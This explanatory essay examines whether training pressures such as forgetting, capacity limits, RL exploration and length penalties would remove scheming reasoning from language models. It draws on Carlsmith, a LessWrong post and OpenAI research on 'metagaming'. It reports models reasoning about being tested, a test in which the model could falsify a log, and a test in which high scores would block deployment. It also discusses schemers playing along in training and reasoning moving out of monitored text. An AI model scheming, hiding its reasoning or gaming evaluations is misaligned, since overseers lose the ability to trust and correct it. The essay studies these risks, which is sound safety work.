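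Commercial training pipelines cause less forgetting than many laboratory studies suggest, but average scores hide some of the losses. If a model loses 5% of its correct answers and gains as many new ones, its average stays the same, but someone who needed one of the lost facts is worse off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions question by question, correcting for lucky guesses. It found low to moderate forgetting overall, with larger losses in culture and general knowledge and gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models tended to forget less.

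The losses in culture and knowledge don't confirm the rarest-first rule, because Harmon and colleagues didn't measure how rare the forgotten facts were, and some may only have become harder to retrieve. Public tests also mostly cover things that many people know. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most studies of forgetting cover only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in practice, so the loss of a very rare skill could easily go unnoticed.

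### How soon would reclaimed room pay off?

If a network contains extra reasoning that uses as much room as one skill, training could reuse that room, but the two theories suggest very different benefits from doing so. This difference is inferred from the models, and no experiment has tested it.

Under smooth approximation, each parameter that becomes useful again immediately makes the approximation slightly finer and reduces the loss a little, so gradient descent could recover the capacity gradually.

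In the quanta model, free room doesn't help a network until it has learned another skill. The time to learn a skill grows with its rank n as n^(α+1), so if α is 0.34, the millionth skill takes about 110 million times as long as the first. A network that has only just filled its room with a million skills has been learning the last of them for the whole run, and the next would take about as long again. On this account, reclaiming room could help only after training had doubled in length.

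The delay depends heavily on the training algorithm. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues also describe an idealised "Domino model", in which the network learns one skill at a time and each takes the same number of steps. A network that had learned a million skills would need only a millionth more training to learn the next. The model assumes that the algorithm ignores the size of the gradient and that each skill comes up far less often than the one before. Neighbouring skills in a long tail are almost equally common, so the real delay is probably longer.

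The measured exponents also suggest something in between. If later skills take no longer to learn than earlier ones, the loss should fall with training steps S as S^(−α), which is faster than the quanta model's S^(−α/(α+1)). When Liu and colleagues trained real networks on the parity puzzle with Adam, the best settings gave exponents between these two. For language models, they point out that the Domino model better fits the corrected Hoffmann exponents for size and data, which are nearly equal.

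Even a long delay doesn't remove the pressure completely. Networks can learn skills after long periods without visible progress, so gradient descent must have a slight slope to follow.

Training may also do little to preserve the extra reasoning. If the reasoning makes no difference to the network's outputs, removing it wouldn't raise the loss, so gradients from other skills can overwrite it without first freeing any capacity. A schemer's decision to play along is different, because the schemer's good behaviour depends on it. Removing only that decision would raise the loss, so training would have to supply another motive at the same time.

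Carlsmith describes one way this could happen. A schemer stores the conclusion that it should do well in training. Once that conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might fix it in place and remove the goals that led to it. The network would then no longer be a schemer, and the loss wouldn't have to rise at any point in the process.

### Rare on the web but common in later training

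How often a model uses a skill depends on the data. Pretraining uses mostly ordinary text, while reinforcement learning often concentrates on tasks such as mathematics and programming, and the finished model's users may want something different from both.

Suppose extra reasoning displaces a skill that comes up once in 10 million tokens of web text, and each failure adds 5.5 nats to the loss on that token. The average pretraining loss rises by 0.00000055 nats, which is too small to notice. But if 1% of the tasks in reinforcement learning need that skill and the network now fails them all, its average reward falls by up to one percentage point.

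But training can't always correct a visible loss of reward. Algorithms such as GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its R1 models, generate several attempts at each problem and score each attempt relative to the others. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score, and the network learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts, a network that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success, compared with 15% for a network that succeeds 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a skill that has got slightly worse much more easily than one that has disappeared. Developers might notice the gap and add examples of the missing skill, but the network would then need room for it and might lose a different skill instead of the extra reasoning.

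It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning can add. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the amount in megabytes, because a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model (one that has only had pretraining) into a reasoning model. The base model's parameters take up terabytes. Harmon and colleagues suggest that gains after instruction tuning come largely from better use of knowledge the model already had. If so, later training would have trouble teaching a skill the network didn't learn in pretraining.

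Reasoning that first appeared during reinforcement learning might also take up few parameters. Five megabytes of transcripts is 40 million bits, which would fit in 20 million parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts. That is 0.002% of a trillion-parameter network. This estimate is rough because it is based on how little information can teach the behaviour, and training may change a different number of parameters to produce it.

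Carlsmith describes another possible disadvantage for schemers, the "not your passion" argument. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will eventually be paid. The first may develop better habits and instincts for the work. Similarly, a network whose machinery is all directed at its tasks might outperform one that must reason from a distant goal to why it should do them well. Scheming could then reduce reward by more than the room it takes up would suggest. Carlsmith considers this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

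### Reasoning that takes tokens instead of parameters

A model that reasons in writing can also scheme in writing. The scheming then mostly takes extra tokens, which don't displace any skills, but they make answers slower and may use up a limited token budget.

The LessWrong post forecasts that reinforcement learning would not remove a short scheming passage, partly because of poor exploration. If a model starts nearly every attempt with the same passage, there are few attempts without it to compare against. A mild length penalty would then have little effect, however long training lasted.

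Even with good exploration, the effect could be hard to detect. Suppose the passage is 50 tokens long, the penalty is one percentage point of reward per thousand tokens, and half the attempts at each problem succeed. Leaving out the passage improves the reward by 0.05 percentage points. If a run has 10,000 steps with 500 attempts each, and half the attempts include the passage, the random error in the difference in average reward between attempts with and without it is also about 0.05 points. The whole run would therefore provide barely enough evidence that the passage was a waste.

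Despite the weak pressure on length, the post lowers its estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AI systems that could speed up safety research tenfold. One reason is that models like DeepSeek-R1 mostly showed no scheming in their written reasoning in ordinary training environments. The post attributes this to pretraining on mostly benign human reasoning, and to the same parameters producing both the reasoning and the answers, so that good conduct in one may carry over to the other.

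In the comments, a researcher who had worked on training against scheming objected that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned at great length about what would earn reward. The researcher thought current models don't scheme because they lack hidden long-term goals, which they might acquire as developers train them on longer tasks. The post's author replied that the examples came from environments that pointed the model towards such behaviour. They disagree about why current models don't scheme, but neither attributes it to the extra reasoning that scheming would require.

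Some reasoning about training becomes more common during reinforcement learning. In a 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya study metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Over part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming more broadly also increased on tests of engineering ability.

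In one test, where the model could falsify a log, metagaming steadily increased while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the models were not simply writing more. Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of this stage and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log test but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. It rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test where high scores would block the model's deployment. The fall in the log test could mean that the model had stopped reasoning this way, or only that it had stopped writing it down.

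Metagaming differs from scheming, since an honest model might also wonder how a task will be graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think metagaming may be broadly useful for earning reward, though they haven't shown that this is why it increased. If it is useful, the capacity it takes up doesn't count as displaced, and a schemer could reuse it without needing extra capacity.

The pressure to keep reasoning short may also grow. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen says models use fewer reasoning tokens with each release, as they get better at reasoning within a single pass through the network. A 50-token passage is 1% of a 5,000-token budget but 10% of a 500-token one. A tighter budget might discourage scheming, but it might also move the reasoning from the text into the network's internal activity, where it would be harder to monitor and would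 need its own parameters.

### Do small pressures add up?

These penalties may be too small to do much against scheming, as Carlsmith's point about slack suggests. But training takes a very large number of steps, so even a tiny penalty could have a large effect if it always pushed in the same direction.

How much the loss rises depends heavily on how much capacity is displaced. For a rough calculation, suppose the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, and each step uses four million tokens. The average loss then varies by about 0.00125 nats from step to step by chance. Displacing 0.1% of a trillion-parameter network raises the loss by about 0.000014 nats, roughly a ninetieth of that variation.

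The effect of a consistent push grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while that of random pushes grows only with the square root of that number. If both act on the same part of the network, the consistent push becomes stronger after about 8,000 (90²) steps. That is around 30 billion tokens, a tiny part of a ten-trillion-token run. But the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/f², where f is the fraction of the network that the extra reasoning takes up. If that fraction is only 0.002%, the push needs 2,500 times as long, or nearly 80 trillion tokens, so a ten-trillion-token run would end long before the push had much effect.

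The calculation also assumes the push exists at every step. That is plausible if a network is a smooth approximation, because each bit of freed room reduces the loss immediately. It is less plausible if the room is useless until the network has learned a whole new skill, or if removing the scheming would temporarily make the network behave worse. In those cases, a longer run might not help, because there might be no consistent push to accumulate.

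Developers could make the pressure stronger. Carlsmith suggests giving models less time or computing power, and setting more sophisticated traps, so that a schemer has to think harder to tell a real opportunity from a fake one. He warns that some of these measures amount to using less capable models, and that developers would have to avoid making training too uncompetitive.
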